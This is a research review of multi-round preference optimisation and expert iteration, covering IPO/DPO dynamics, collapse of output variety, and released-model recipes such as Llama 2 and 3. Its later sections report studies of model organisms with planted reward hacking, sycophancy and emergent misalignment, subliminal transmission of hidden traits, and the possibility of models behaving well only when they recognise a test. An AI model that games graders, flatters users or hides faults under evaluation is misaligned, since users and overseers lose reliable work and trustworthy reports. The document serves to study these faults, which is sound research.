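In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analysed preference optimisation over many rounds, where each new policy supplies some of the answers and part of the reference policy for the next round. They mainly studied IPO because its optimum has a simple formula for any pattern of preferences, including those that the Bradley–Terry model can't describe.

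Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that judges prefer answer i to answer j, and let $\mu$ be the distribution that supplies both answers in each comparison. IPO maximises the policy's win rate against answers from $\mu$, minus a KL penalty. The optimum is

$$\pi^*_i \propto \pi_{\text{ref},i}\, e^{w_i/\beta}, \qquad w_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_j$$

where $w_i$ is the win rate of answer i. Chen and colleagues define $\beta$ the other way up, as a multiplier on the win rate. The formulas here use DPO's convention, in which a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to the reference.

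IPO's ideal target is DPO's with a win rate in place of the reward. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the same $\beta$ differs in strength between the two methods. An answer's win rate also depends on the answers it is compared with, so changing the sampled answers changes IPO's target. DPO's target stays the same if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

In the repeated version, two settings control the feedback. The reference is a mixture of the current policy and a fixed one, with weight $\alpha$ on the current policy. The compared answers come from the current policy with probability $\lambda$ and from a fixed source $\pi_0$ otherwise. Each round then gives

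$$\pi_{t+1,i} \propto \pi_{t,i}^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref},i}^{1-\alpha}\,e^{w_{t,i}/\beta}, \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0$$

where $w_{t,i}$ is the win rate against answers from $\mu_t$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ keeps the original reference, and $\alpha = 1$ replaces it every round. Setting $\lambda = 1$ makes all the samples on-policy.

### Cycles and collapse

Preferences can form a cycle when judges care about several qualities. Most might prefer a short answer to a friendly one, a friendly one to a thorough one, and a thorough one to a short one. Suppose each answer beats the next with probability $\tfrac12 + a$. Giving all three the same probability is then a fixed point, but Chen and colleagues prove that policies starting near it oscillate and never settle if

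$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

As short answers become common, thorough ones win more comparisons. Training then makes thorough answers common, which favours friendly ones, and once those are common, short answers are favoured again. If the reference is replaced completely each round, this cycle occurs at any $\beta$, provided some of the samples are on-policy. With a fixed reference, on-policy samples and 70% preferences ($a = 0.2$), it occurs when $\beta$ is below about 0.115.

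They also prove that the policy converges to a single fixed point from any start if

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\left\|P - \tfrac12\right\| < 1$$

The double bars denote the norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix of preferences, measured from 50%, can stretch a vector. In the same example, the condition guarantees convergence when $\beta$ is above 0.173. The condition is conservative, and the norm usually grows with the number of answers that judges can tell apart, so real language models would need a very strong penalty to satisfy it.

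When preferences contain no cycles, the policy can collapse onto one answer. Chen and colleagues studied strongly transitive preferences, in which the answers have a fixed order and, among any three, judges prefer the best to the worst at least as strongly as they prefer the best to the middle or the middle to the worst. Bradley–Terry preferences have this property. If each round replaces the reference completely, the top answer eventually takes all the probability. If $\alpha$ is below 1, other answers keep some probability, but the policy becomes more concentrated as $\lambda/\big(\beta(1-\alpha)\big)$ grows.

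Setting $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t$ in the update shows why $\alpha$ matters so much. At a fixed point,

$$\pi_i \propto \pi_{\text{ref},i}\,e^{w_i/(\beta(1-\alpha))}$$

so in the long run $\alpha = 0.9$ weakens the penalty tenfold. Take the earlier example of answers A, B and C, with starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With on-policy samples, $\beta = 0.1$ and a fixed reference, the probabilities settle at about 0.08, 0.22 and 0.70. With $\alpha = 0.9$, C gets practically everything.

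This formula also qualifies the paper's conclusion that a more diverse reference can't fundamentally prevent concentration because repeated rounds dilute its influence. For $\alpha$ below 1, the fixed reference keeps its full weight in the limit, and the preferences outweigh it only when they are strong relative to $\beta(1-\alpha)$.

To test the theory, the researchers built preference tables for sets of four answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of answers rated on several qualities. For each pair of answers, they chose one quality at random and turned the difference in scores into a preference probability. This gave 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 strongly transitive ones, and they simulated 3,000 rounds on each. Larger values of $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\beta$ produced stronger oscillations in the tables with cycles and lower final entropy in the strongly transitive ones. These simulations check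 the mathematics on realistic numbers, but they involved no language-model training. Choosing a quality separately for each pair also makes cycles more likely than if judges weighed all the qualities each time.

The theorems cover IPO, and a parallel analysis of DPO reaches the same qualitative conclusions. They do not cover imitation of winners, but a similar calculation is possible for a model that perfectly imitates the winner of each pair of its own samples. In the three-answer cycle with $a = 0.2$, this model also drifts away from equal probabilities, but the distance grows by less than 3% a round, compared with 53% for IPO with a fully refreshed reference and $\beta = 0.1$. Cycles are impossible when a reward model gives each answer one fixed score. Collapse is therefore a greater risk than oscillation for most versions of expert iteration and for iterative DPO with such a reward model.

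### Expert iteration round by round

Singh and colleagues give the most detailed results on how expert iteration changes over rounds. They applied ReST-EM to Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 competition maths problems from MATH and, separately, 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. In each round they sampled 32 solutions per maths problem or 64 per programming problem, and kept at most ten correct ones per problem so that easy problems would not dominate. They finetuned the original base model on these.

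On MATH, the largest model scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. The researchers also ran a single round with three times as many solutions per problem, all sampled from the base model, and it scored 40.3%. This run used the same loss and total number of samples as the three-round version, so the comparison isolates the effect of repetition in expert iteration. However, the gain of 1.6 points is small and comes from single runs. In another of their experiments, a model trained on 4,000 questions did slightly worse than one trained on 2,000, which suggests that results vary noticeably between runs.

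On APPS, most of the improvement came in the first round. The second round made the models worse on both APPS and HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark. Accuracy on the training problems still rose steadily with each round, a sign of overfitting. Singh and colleagues suspect that the small number of problems caused the overfitting.

Tests for forgotten skills on Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, found no major decline on any of them. The model trained on maths did better than the base model when it reasoned step by step. Restarting from the base model each round limits how much a model can forget. However, Big-Bench Hard mostly tests reasoning, so it would miss losses like the one Meta reported when an intermediate version of Llama 2 became worse at rhyming.

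The finetuned model's solutions also stayed varied by one measure, since its pass@k was higher than the base model's at every k tested. A majority vote over 64 solutions was right 48.8% of the time, compared with 44.0% for the base model. The lead in pass@k was usually largest at k = 1, so the solutions may still have become somewhat less varied.

### Better scores from narrower answers

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, found clearer signs of narrowing. They first finetuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on correct solutions from the datasets. They then ran several rounds of DPO, SFT on the models' own correct answers, or the two in alternation. Each round continued from the newest model, unlike in ReST-EM. The four tasks were answering common-sense questions, solving two sets of maths problems and writing short programs. Accuracy generally rose, then levelled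 off or slipped after four or five rounds.

Whether DPO or SFT worked better depended on how accurate the model already was. In all eight combinations of model and task where more than half of the initial model's samples were correct, the best round of iterative DPO beat the best round of iterative SFT. In the other four, SFT won. On grade-school maths, for example, Llama 2 reached 53.9% with SFT and 48.5% with DPO, while the stronger Mistral reached 68.9% with SFT and 71.0% with DPO. Wu and colleagues chose the best rounds by test accuracy, which inflates both methods' scores, but the pattern held in all twelve combinations.

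They then took the problems that later Mistral models solved but the first model got wrong with its most likely answer, and sampled up to 64 answers to each from the first model. These nearly always included a correct one. Training had mostly raised the probability of correct answers the model could already produce, rather than teaching it to solve new problems. The evidence is weaker for the common-sense questions, because 64 guesses among a few options will usually include the right one.

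Three measures of variety, calculated from 50 sampled answers to each problem, fell over the rounds for every method: the number of distinct word sequences, how much the answers differed in meaning, and, for maths, the share of distinct equations. They fell among both correct and incorrect answers. Iterative DPO kept slightly more variety of meaning than iterative SFT.

Less varied answers were associated with worse performance on unfamiliar problems. After training on grade-school maths by SFT or by alternation, models did worse on harder algebra problems. Models trained by iterative DPO did better overall, but the gap in performance between the easiest and hardest problems widened.

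An ideal filter would not cause this narrowing, because it keeps correct answers in their original proportions. But a finite sample often misses rare approaches, and training on that sample makes them rarer still. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves a related result for reinforcement learning. Correct answers that were already likely have a better chance of gaining probability, and they gain more when they do.

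*No Model Required* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeated finetuning reduced variety most in creative tasks, and variety of sentence structure fell fastest. In the paper's own experiment, filtering the training text by its unpredictability worked better than filtering it by a model's log-probabilities.

### Retraining on chosen outputs

Researchers use the term model collapse for what happens when models train repeatedly on their own unfiltered outputs: rare outputs disappear first, and eventually most of the variety goes. Selection changes the outcome. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, assume that a judge picks one of K samples with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where r is the sample's reward, and that the next model perfectly imitates the picks. They prove that

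$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}] \ge \mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(e^{r})}{e^{r_{\max}}}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward available at the start. The average of $e^{r}$ therefore keeps rising for as long as the model's answers differ in reward, and in the limit only answers with the highest reward remain. If several answers share it, they keep their original proportions. This ideal loop therefore removes worse answers but preserves variety among equally good ones.

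When K is very large, each round multiplies every answer's probability by $e^{r}$ and rescales. This is the same as an ideal round of DPO with a refreshed reference and $\beta = 1$. Finetuning only on winning answers can therefore lead to the same collapse as repeated preference optimisation.

Small changes in the rewards can also lead to a very different final model. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove this in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, which extends the analysis to judges with differing tastes. If two answers are nearly tied for the top reward, a slight error in the rewards can determine which one the model ends up always giving.

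Mixing in data from a fixed source prevents complete collapse. If a share $\alpha$ of each round's data comes from the starting model, no answer can fall below $\alpha$ times its original probability. In the earlier example, a 20% share and a very large K lead to final probabilities of about 0.14 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.77 for C, whereas the pure loop would give C a probability of 1. The drawback is that the poor answer A also keeps some probability.

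Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop converges to a single, stable result if the fixed share exceeds $1 - 1/K$, where $K$ is the number of samples the judge picks from. This threshold is half the data for two samples and 87.5% for eight. Smaller shares may still work, but the proof does not cover them.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) retrained an image generator on a mix of real images and maliciously selected synthetic ones, and found that a limited amount of real data was not enough to protect the generator from the malicious selection.

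### Safeguards

The most direct evidence for restarting from the base or SFT model comes from expert iteration, where Singh and colleagues compared it with continued training and found better transfer from APPS to HumanEval. Wolf and colleagues found the same for repeated PPO. Restarting discards anything the previous model learned that isn't in the training data, so it works best with a good record of earlier answers. In the small multi-round experiment on corrected summaries, retraining helped only when it used the data from all three rounds.

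Keeping the old data and adding to it is generally safer than replacing it. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which training was more robust when model-generated samples accumulated alongside the original data, and even a small amount of real data helped stabilise it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends including human data in every round, tracking the variety of outputs, and returning to an earlier checkpoint if variety declines. Much of this evidence comes from image generators and simplified mathematical models, so the right proportion of real to model-generated data for language models remains unclear.

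The evidence for using new prompts in each round is indirect, because Singh and colleagues did not test whether doing so would have prevented the decline on APPS. Overfitting was worse on the smaller of ReST-EM's two datasets, and gains on MATH generally grew with the number of questions, although 1,000 questions were enough for a large improvement.

In Chen and colleagues' theory, a KL penalty counteracts both oscillation and collapse, but only if at least part of the reference stays fixed. The penalty does not guarantee varied outputs, as the entropy measurements in *ReCo* show. Razin and colleagues' models also refused less often after DPO training, despite the KL penalty implicit in DPO's loss.

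Stopping early helps with every method, but the best stopping point varies widely. DPO on summaries did best after one pass through the data. ReST-EM did best after one round on APPS but was still improving after three on MATH, while the models in Wu and colleagues' experiments levelled off after four or five. Developers therefore need held-out prompts to decide when to stop. They need to measure variety as well as accuracy on those prompts, because variety in Wu and colleagues' experiments was already falling while accuracy was still rising.

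## Effects on models with known misbehaviour

A model that trains on its own answers also trains on any faults they contain. Selection may filter out the faulty answers, or the judge may score them higher. Researchers can test which happens by deliberately training a model to show a known fault (a "model organism"), then measuring the fault before and after further training.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) reports experiments at the UK AI Security Institute that applied consistency training to 108 model organisms. Consistency training covers methods that make a model's answers consistent across samples or across versions of a prompt. Five of the seven methods tested amount to one round of finetuning on the model's own selected or revised answers, so they closely resemble rejection-sampling finetuning.

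### Planting a fault

In each experiment, the researchers first finetuned an openly available model to show one fault. They then had the model answer a few hundred new prompts, and selected or revised its answers to make training targets. Finally, they finetuned the model on those targets and measured how often the fault still appeared.

They planted four faults:

- Reward hacking, or exploiting a grader, included writing code that returned the expected test results without solving the problem.
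- Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after narrow training, in this case on risky financial advice.
- A spurious correlation is a misleading shortcut. The models learned to rate restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned the ambience.
- Sycophancy is agreeing with users even when they are wrong. About 20 maths examples, in which users gave correct answers and the model confirmed them, taught the models to confirm wrong answers too.

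Five models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, with five random seeds each, gave 100 model organisms. Two 70-billion-parameter models gave another eight.

To make training targets, self-confidence sampled three answers and kept the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability. Diverse decoding generated three answers by different procedures and used a separate ranking model to choose one. Multi-view consistency kept an answer only if the model gave an equivalent one when it reasoned step by step or replied in a structured format. In self-refinement, the model revised its draft. In self-rewarding, the model scored a single answer and was trained on that answer with the score attached.

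The other two methods, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) and activation consistency training (ACT), train the model to treat a misleading prompt as it would a clean version of the same request. BCT matches the model's outputs on the two prompts, and ACT matches its internal activations.

### Results by fault

The table shows how often runs reduced each fault. Runs with no change count as not reducing it. The paper's text mentions 602 runs, but its tables add up to 682.

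| Fault | Average rate before | Fell, all seven methods | Fell, five methods using selected or revised answers | Average change for the five, models up to 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 111 of 175 (63%) | 72 of 135 (53%) | −9.1 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 115 of 160 (72%) | 77 of 120 (64%) | −1.8 points |
| Spurious correlations | 40.3% | 86 of 173 (50%) | 66 of 133 (50%) | −0.3 points |
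| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 43 of 174 (25%) | 34 of 134 (25%) | +4.2 points |

Africa and Mani conclude that consistency training generally suppresses reward hacking and emergent misalignment and amplifies sycophancy. Much of the evidence that it suppresses reward hacking comes from BCT and ACT, which lowered it in 39 of 40 runs. The five methods closest to expert iteration lowered it in only slightly more than half of their runs. Diverse decoding and self-refinement each did so in 20 of 27 runs, and the other three in 10 or 11 of 27.

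BCT and ACT may also have damaged the models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, models averaged 26% after BCT and 28% after ACT, compared with 52% to 53% after the other methods. A model that has lost most of its abilities will also hack fewer tests. However, the paper's capability averages are inconsistent between tables, so these figures justify checking for damage but don't prove it.

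The change in sycophancy depended on the starting model. Averaged across the five methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but fell by 0.2 points in the version Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Sycophancy may therefore be less of a concern for developers who start with an instruction-tuned model.

The effects also depended on model size. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose by 23 points on average and did not fall in any of ten runs, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by 22 points. These runs used only one seed per model, but they suggest that results from small models may not carry over to larger ones.

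The average score on StrongREJECT, a general safety benchmark that measures compliance with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and 489 of 494 runs showed an increase. One passage in the appendix describes higher scores as safer, but the main text and the figure describe them as more harmful, which fits what the benchmark measures.

Africa and Mani suggest that some faults are more coherent than others. On their account, sycophancy is one simple strategy that works for any prompt, agreeing with the user, so training for consistency reinforces it, whereas reward hacking takes many forms that are seldom consistent with one another. To support this, they compared the answers that an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model gave to the same prompts, and found about ten times as much KL divergence for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this comparison measures how much two models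 differ, not how stable one model's behaviour is, and coding tasks may simply allow more varied answers than checking a sum. The reversal at 70 billion parameters fits the theory only if larger models hack more coherently, which they propose but did not test.

### When higher scores go with the fault

The paper's main theoretical result covers any method that samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ is faulty. For a given prompt, the chance that the selected answer is faulty is

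$$P(\text{selected answer is faulty}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(S_{\max})\big]$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the highest of the k scores. Drawing more samples shifts $S_{\max}$ upwards. If faults are more common among higher-scoring answers, selection therefore amplifies the fault, and larger k amplifies it further. If they are less common, selection suppresses it. If $\eta$ is flat, selection makes no difference.

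Suppose half of a model's answers to some prompt get a high score and half get a low one. Of the high-scoring answers, 60% agree with the user's mistake, compared with 40% of the low-scoring ones, so a random answer is sycophantic half the time. Best-of-4 picks a high-scoring answer unless all four samples score low, which happens one time in 16. The selected answer is therefore sycophantic with probability $0.6 \times \tfrac{15}{16} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{16}$, or about 59%. If the two percentages were swapped, this probability would be about 41%.

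Repeated rounds follow the same path if the judge is fixed and imitation is perfect. Successive rounds of best-of-2 would raise sycophancy from 50% to 55%, then 59%, then almost 60%. The ceiling is the fault rate among the answers the judge scores highest, which is 60% in this example but would be 100% if every top-scoring answer were faulty.

Developers can estimate $\eta$ before training by scoring a sample of answers and checking them for the fault. When Africa and Mani did so, most of the curves of fault rate against score were nearly flat. For reward hacking in one 70-billion-parameter model, using diverse decoding's scores, the fault rate varied between 47% and 56% across ten score bands. Selecting by that score could not have changed the rate by more than nine points, so something other than the choice among samples must have caused most of the 23-point increase.

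### Training without selection, and with a reward model

The researchers removed the selection step to isolate that cause. The flawed model gave its most likely answer to each prompt, and they finetuned it on all these answers. They used four models with five seeds each, or 20 runs per fault.

In another appendix, the researchers tested one round of rejection-sampling finetuning, the variant closest to standard practice. The flawed model generated several answers to each prompt, an independent reward model (Skywork-Reward-V2) picked the best, and the researchers finetuned the flawed model on the chosen answers. They used the same four models and the same number of runs.

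| Fault | No selection: runs in which it fell | Average change | Reward model: runs in which it fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 14 of 20 | −7.1 points | 13 of 20 | −6.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 16 of 20 | −0.8 points | 15 of 20 | −0.5 points |
| Spurious correlations | 8 of 20 | +1.2 points | 8 of 20 | +1.7 points |
| Sycophancy | 6 of 20 | −0.7 points | 2 of 20 | +1.5 points |

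For the first three faults, choosing answers with a reward model made almost no difference. Much of the improvement in reward hacking came from finetuning on the model's own answers, regardless of which were chosen. Diverse decoding was an exception, as it reduced reward hacking significantly more than training without selection did.

Africa and Mani attribute the rise in sycophancy to selection and revision, and they call the reward-model result their strongest evidence in that experiment. Selection with the reward model reduced sycophancy in only two of 20 runs, which is very different from an even split. But training without selection reduced it in only six of 20, and chance could explain the difference. The two methods with the largest average increases, self-refinement and self-rewarding, do not choose among samples, while diverse decoding does and lowered sycophancy slightly. The evidence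 that selection itself raises sycophancy is therefore weak, although the reward model clearly did not remove the fault.

It is less clear why finetuning on unselected answers should help, since a model that perfectly imitated random samples of its own answers would not change. Africa and Mani point to a shift between the model's usual outputs and the targets, but acknowledge that they lack a full causal account. A simpler possibility is forgetting, since the planted habits were new and further training on other prompts may have weakened them. Finetuning the flawed models on unrelated text would test this.

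### Copying the model's own better answers

A model can often answer one version of a question well and another badly. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used this to compare SFT with DPO on models without planted faults. They altered multiple-choice questions by adding a sentence in which the user favoured a wrong option. In the SFT method, called BCT, the target for each altered question was the model's own answer to the plain version. For DPO, they used the same target as the preferred answer and the model's reply to the altered question as the rejected one.

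Both methods therefore use the same preferred answers, but only preference optimisation also uses the bad ones. The table gives the percentage of new questions on which each model avoided sycophancy.

| Model | Before | SFT on its own clean answers | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 72.5 |
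| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 73.0 |

SFT did better on every model but the smallest, and DPO made Gemini 2.5 Flash more sycophantic. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models to refuse harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Both methods worked well on Gemini. On one test, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 67.8% to 2.9% with SFT and 3.5% with DPO. But the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that Gemini answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1% with SFT and 63.8% with DPO. On three of the four Gemma models, DPO blocked more of the jailbreaks in that test than SFT, but it usually reduced helpfulness more, as it had on Gemini.

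These results suggest that contrasting good answers with bad ones is not always better at correcting a fault. However, they cover only a single round, and they use a clean prompt in place of the judge used in expert iteration.

BCT reduced sycophancy here but raised it by an average of 10 points in the models with planted misbehaviour. Africa and Mani explain that their models were already sycophantic on clean prompts, so the training targets were sycophantic too. Irpan and colleagues also warn that the method can make a model consistently unsafe, and they kept only the jailbreak prompts whose plain versions the model had originally refused.

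### Traits that a filter does not see

Filtering out every faulty answer may not keep misbehaviour out of the finetuned model. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a preference through text that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). A "teacher" model is instructed to love a particular animal and then continues sequences of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that isn't purely correctly formatted numbers and finetune a "student" on the rest, without the instruction. The student sometimes names the teacher's animal when asked for its favourite.

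Nief and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The share of its answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but fell to 12.9% when they removed the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) the student had seen during training. The effect also depended on the size of the LoRA matrices they trained, and disappeared when they updated all of the model's weights instead. Africa and Mani had planned to include subliminal learning as a fifth fault, but dropped it because fewer than five of their 25 attempts produced a measurable preference.

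Teacher models can also pass on preferences through ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals, and a filter removed paraphrases that changed the meaning. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher still chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, about 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

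Subliminal learning could weaken one safeguard in expert iteration, which is restarting from the original model each round. Restarting discards the previous model's weights, but the new model still trains on the previous model's answers, and these could transmit a hidden trait. None of these experiments tested that, and subliminal learning's dependence on LoRA makes it uncertain how often it would happen in full finetuning.

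A filter that checks final answers can let through visible but misleading reasoning as well as hidden signals. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of them wrong. A system prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests at any cost, and it special-cased its code to fit them 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem and kept only honest solutions, which they checked with a language model and by hand, leaving 146 examples. They then finetuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the encouraging prompt.

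The finetuned model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind, although every solution in its training data was honest. The likely cause is the reasoning before the solutions. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. Training on the same data also raised the hack rate of GPT-4o. It lowered the rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started high, but by less than training with the original prompt did. Since the effect also appeared in other models, a hidden signal specific to GPT-4o-mini can't fully explain it.

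When Azarbal and colleagues kept the encouraging prompt during training, as ordinary rejection-sampling finetuning would, GPT-4o-mini hacked less. The risk came from sampling with one prompt and training with another. STaR has a similar mismatch when it generates solutions with a hint and trains on them without it, though the hint does not encourage cheating. The experiment covers only one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. It also lacks a control trained on the solutions without the reasoning, which would test the proposed explanation directly.

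### Traits passed on by the judge

In expert iteration, the judge can also introduce a trait that the model lacked. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested this with SFT and DPO, each over one and two rounds. A neutral Qwen 2.5 7B model wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The judge, another copy of the same model, compared each sequence's likelihood with and without an instruction to love a certain animal, and ranked the sequences by how much the instruction raised their likelihood. SFT used the sequence ranked highest, and DPO paired it with the one ranked lowest.

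To measure the effect, the researchers trained a second model with the judge's choices reversed. The table shows the difference between the two models' preferences for the animal, on the paper's scale.

| Animal | SFT, round 1 | SFT, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

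The trait grew over two rounds of SFT and shrank over two rounds of DPO, but DPO transmitted far more of it for cats and lions, even after the second round. This may be partly because DPO trained on up to 30,000 examples, compared with 10,000 for SFT. The second-round decline for cats came entirely from the model trained on reversed choices. The other DPO model's preference for cats, measured against a control, rose slightly from 5.47 to 5.94.

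An animal preference is harmless, and this judge had unusually direct access to the model's probabilities. When Magistrali and colleagues instead asked the instructed judge to pick between two sequences in words, the preference did not transfer in the expected direction. A biased judge could therefore pass on hidden traits, but the evidence does not show that ordinary judging does.

Models can also pick up more serious traits through DPO on pairs that look unrelated to those traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) selected 25,000 of 740,000 ordinary preference pairs with a 1-billion-parameter model, aiming to transmit sycophancy or misalignment. DPO on the selected pairs increased the intended trait in that model and in four unrelated ones, compared with DPO on random pairs. The experiment used a single round of DPO on a fixed dataset and had no SFT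 comparison.

DPO does not reliably remove a planted fault. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) used poisoned reasoning examples to plant a fault in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, then ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions. Afterwards the fault appeared less often, but still more than half the time, and the model's benchmark scores fell.

### Limits of planted faults and single rounds

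A literature search found no study that compares expert iteration and DPO, in one round or several, on models with planted misbehaviour. Irpan and colleagues compare the two methods' training losses on ordinary models, and Magistrali and colleagues compare both the losses and the number of rounds on a harmless preference. Neither experiment shows which method would better remove reward hacking from a model that already does it.

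Planted faults may also be easier to remove than natural ones. A habit learned from 20 examples is probably shallower than one acquired over long training on many tasks. Africa and Mani excluded runs in which the fault did not take hold. They had to do this to measure a change, but it left out models that resisted the fault. The effects of further finetuning could also depend on how the fault was planted. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites earlier work in which interpretability results from model organisms depended strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe.

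None of the four planted faults involved deliberate concealment. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could pass both the filter and the final evaluation. Africa and Mani did not test such deceptive behaviour, but they expect it to be coherent. On their theory, consistency training would therefore reinforce it.

Each fault was also measured after only one round. If reward hacking fell because new training weakened a recent habit, further rounds might keep reducing it. If a judge favours sycophantic answers, further rounds should keep increasing sycophancy until it reaches the rate among the answers the judge prefers. Results from one round can't show whether a small change is a one-off or the start of a trend. To find out, researchers could train the same model organisms for several rounds with the same judge and the same number of samples, using SFT on the winners in one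 arm and DPO on winners and losers in the other.

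## How released models combine the two

Few developers of released language models choose between finetuning on selected answers and preference optimisation, because they want the best model rather than a clean comparison of methods. Meta combined finetuning on selected answers with PPO in 2023 and with DPO in 2024. Newer recipes rely mainly on online reinforcement learning, in which a model generates new answers throughout training and learns from their scores. Some of these recipes first finetune the model on selected answers.

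Technical reports are good evidence of what developers did but weaker evidence of what worked, because the prompts, the judge and the amount of data usually change along with the method. Scores after each stage show how much that stage added at that point in the sequence, but another method might have added as much there. Testing this requires a run that leaves out or replaces one stage, and few reports include one.

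### Selection first, then PPO

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, with chat models of up to 70 billion parameters. Meta began with supervised finetuning on 27,540 human-written examples. The finetuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators' own, so Meta moved most of the annotation effort to comparing model outputs. It collected over a million comparisons in weekly batches and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

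Meta then trained five successive versions. Up to the fourth, it used only rejection-sampling finetuning, drawing samples from the newest model and scoring them with the best available reward model. After that, it also ran PPO on the finetuned model before sampling again.

Meta described rejection sampling and PPO as differing in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling draws many answers to each prompt, all from the model at the start of the round. PPO draws one answer per prompt but updates the model after every batch, so later answers come from a newer version of the model. Repeated rejection sampling narrows this difference because each round samples from an improved model.

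Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples. Meta finetuned the smaller models on that model's best answers, so their training was distillation from a larger model rather than expert iteration.

Meta finetuned the third version only on samples from the second. The new model was better overall but worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta restarted from the base model for each version, which could explain the loss if the second version's samples contained few rhymes. Meta then included the best samples from all earlier versions and reported a considerable improvement, though it gave no figures.

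Measured progress also depended on the judge. Llama 2 scored ahead of ChatGPT on Meta's own reward models from the third version onwards. Its lead was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, with a win rate just above 60% for the last version. In a human evaluation on a separate set of prompts, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, which is close to parity. Meta saw no sign of overoptimisation when it checked its scores against a reward model trained on public data, and suggested that regular updates may have helped to prevent it. But each version also had new comparisons and prompts, so the improvement can't all be due to repeated finetuning.

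### Selection and DPO in the same round

Meta replaced PPO with DPO for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with five steps, for models of up to 405 billion parameters.

1. Annotators compared two answers from different models and sometimes edited the better one.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. The best recent model wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked one.
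4. Meta finetuned the pretrained model on these winners, other model-written examples and a little human-written data.
5. Meta ran DPO on the finetuned model, mainly with the newest comparisons.

Steps 3 and 4 are expert iteration with a restart in every round, and step 5 makes the procedure a form of iterative DPO as well. The DPO pairs were recent but not strictly on-policy, because they came from the previous round's models rather than the model step 4 had just produced.

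Meta added an SFT term to the DPO loss, like Pang and colleagues', with a weight of 0.2, and left formatting tokens out of the loss. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so DPO trains the model to make them more and less likely at once. Meta suspected that this caused repetitive endings and sudden stops. It also tried PPO and reported, without giving scores, that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

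The filter mattered a great deal for programming data. Training the largest model on its own generated code did not help and sometimes made it worse. Meta then ran and tested the code, asked the model to fix any failures, and kept only the dialogues that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but were corrected this way. The process produced roughly a million dialogues for finetuning.

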